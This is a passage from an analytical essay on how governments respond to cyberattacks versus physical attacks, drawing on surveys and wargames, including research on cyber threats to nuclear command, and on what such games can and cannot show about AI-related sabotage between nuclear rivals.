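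A government could base its response to an attack on the damage done or on the means used. A presentation by the Hoover Institution (2020) calls these the effects-based and means-based views. If only effects matter, burning out a data centre's power equipment by hacking should provoke the same response as bombing it. Farrell and Glaser (2018) describe the contrary worry that answering a cyberattack with physical force could be a dangerous escalation. This worry resembles Schelling's point that enemies more easily respect a limit based on a difference in kind.

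In a survey experiment published in 2019 by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to support retaliation with force for a cyberattack than for other attacks that did comparable damage. This comparison is valuable because real cyberattacks usually do less damage than bombs, so historical cases cannot easily show whether people favor restraint because the attack was a cyberattack or because it did less damage.

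Schneider had earlier reviewed a series of US wargames held between 2011 and 2016. Players generally held back their own cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun, and were reluctant to escalate in response to cyberattacks by the other side. The players included people with government experience, which the public survey lacked, but the games did not vary one feature at a time as the survey did.

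If leaders react as the public did, a saboteur can expect to lose less by hacking than by bombing. In the worked example, the victim retaliates half the time and the saboteur's direct losses are 20. Suppose hacking does the same damage but halves the chance of retaliation.

| | Net gain if the victim retaliates 50% of the time | Net gain if the victim retaliates 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 5 | 25 |
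| Nuclear weapons, low-risk mechanism | 10 | 27.5 |

Switching to hacking makes sabotage much more attractive in both rows. With these numbers, the switch matters far more than the nuclear balance, whose effect shrinks from 5 to 2.5. A preference for milder responses to hacking could therefore encourage sabotage between nuclear rivals even if the paradox contributed little.

Some researchers go further and argue that hacking can help to de-escalate military disputes. A 2019 brief from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cited simulations and surveys to support this view, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses. But a later Atlantic Council essay, *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, warns policymakers not to count on hacking as a way out of a crisis, partly because nobody had seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed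 peers.

Better tools could also make the older results out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) examines how AI might change the features that have so far kept most cyber operations from having strategic effects. People who think of hacking as a nuisance may be less forgiving once it can reliably do as much damage as a missile.

### Cyber threats to nuclear command

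The largest of these experiments deals with nuclear weapons directly. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame in which 580 players, working in teams, acted as a country's leaders during a crisis with a nuclear-armed enemy. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to hacking, some could hack the enemy's, some had both conditions and some had neither.

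The design let Schneider and colleagues compare three possibilities. Uncertainty about the technology might frighten leaders into attacking first, or it might make them cautious. Or confidence that their own cyberattack would work might encourage them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

Schneider and colleagues found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because teams that could hack the enemy's command system tended towards more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to let subordinates or machines launch weapons, which would make an accident more likely.

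This somewhat eases the fear that a state will use its weapons before it loses them. But the players faced a flaw in their command system, not a rival close to superintelligence, and leaders might be less patient if they expected their vulnerability to become permanent. The finding about confidence is more worrying when applied to AI. A government might attack because it trusted an exploit that its advanced AI had found in its rival's nuclear command system.

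Schneider (2026) argues that far too much of the research on hacking and nuclear stability relies on unfounded assumptions about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. For example, some scholars expect the links between rivals' networks to make the rivals cautious, while others expect the same links to lead to inadvertent nuclear war.

### What invented crises can show

Games are good at showing what people think they need to know before they act. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise cared so much about who the attacker was that they wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider reports that some kinds of disruption produced reactions she had not expected when she began running simulations.

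Wargames are a poor guide to how often leaders would attack. Players face no real danger if they misjudge the enemy, and few have ever had to make such a decision. The designers also choose the crisis, the information players get and often their options, so any count of attacks would partly reflect those choices.

A small number of runs also makes it hard to detect rare events. If real leaders would attack in 5% of crises like the one in a game, and players behaved exactly as leaders do, four runs would have an 81% chance of producing no attack. Running the game 43 times would reduce that chance to 11%, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty about whether players behave as leaders would.

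A better-designed game could test the paradox more directly by giving many teams the same report about a rival's AI project and varying only the nuclear balance. Both sides would have secure nuclear forces in some versions, vulnerable forces in others, and no nuclear weapons in the rest. If the paradox is right, teams should choose sabotage more often when both forces are secure than when they are vulnerable. The teams' discussions would also help to separate the two mechanisms.
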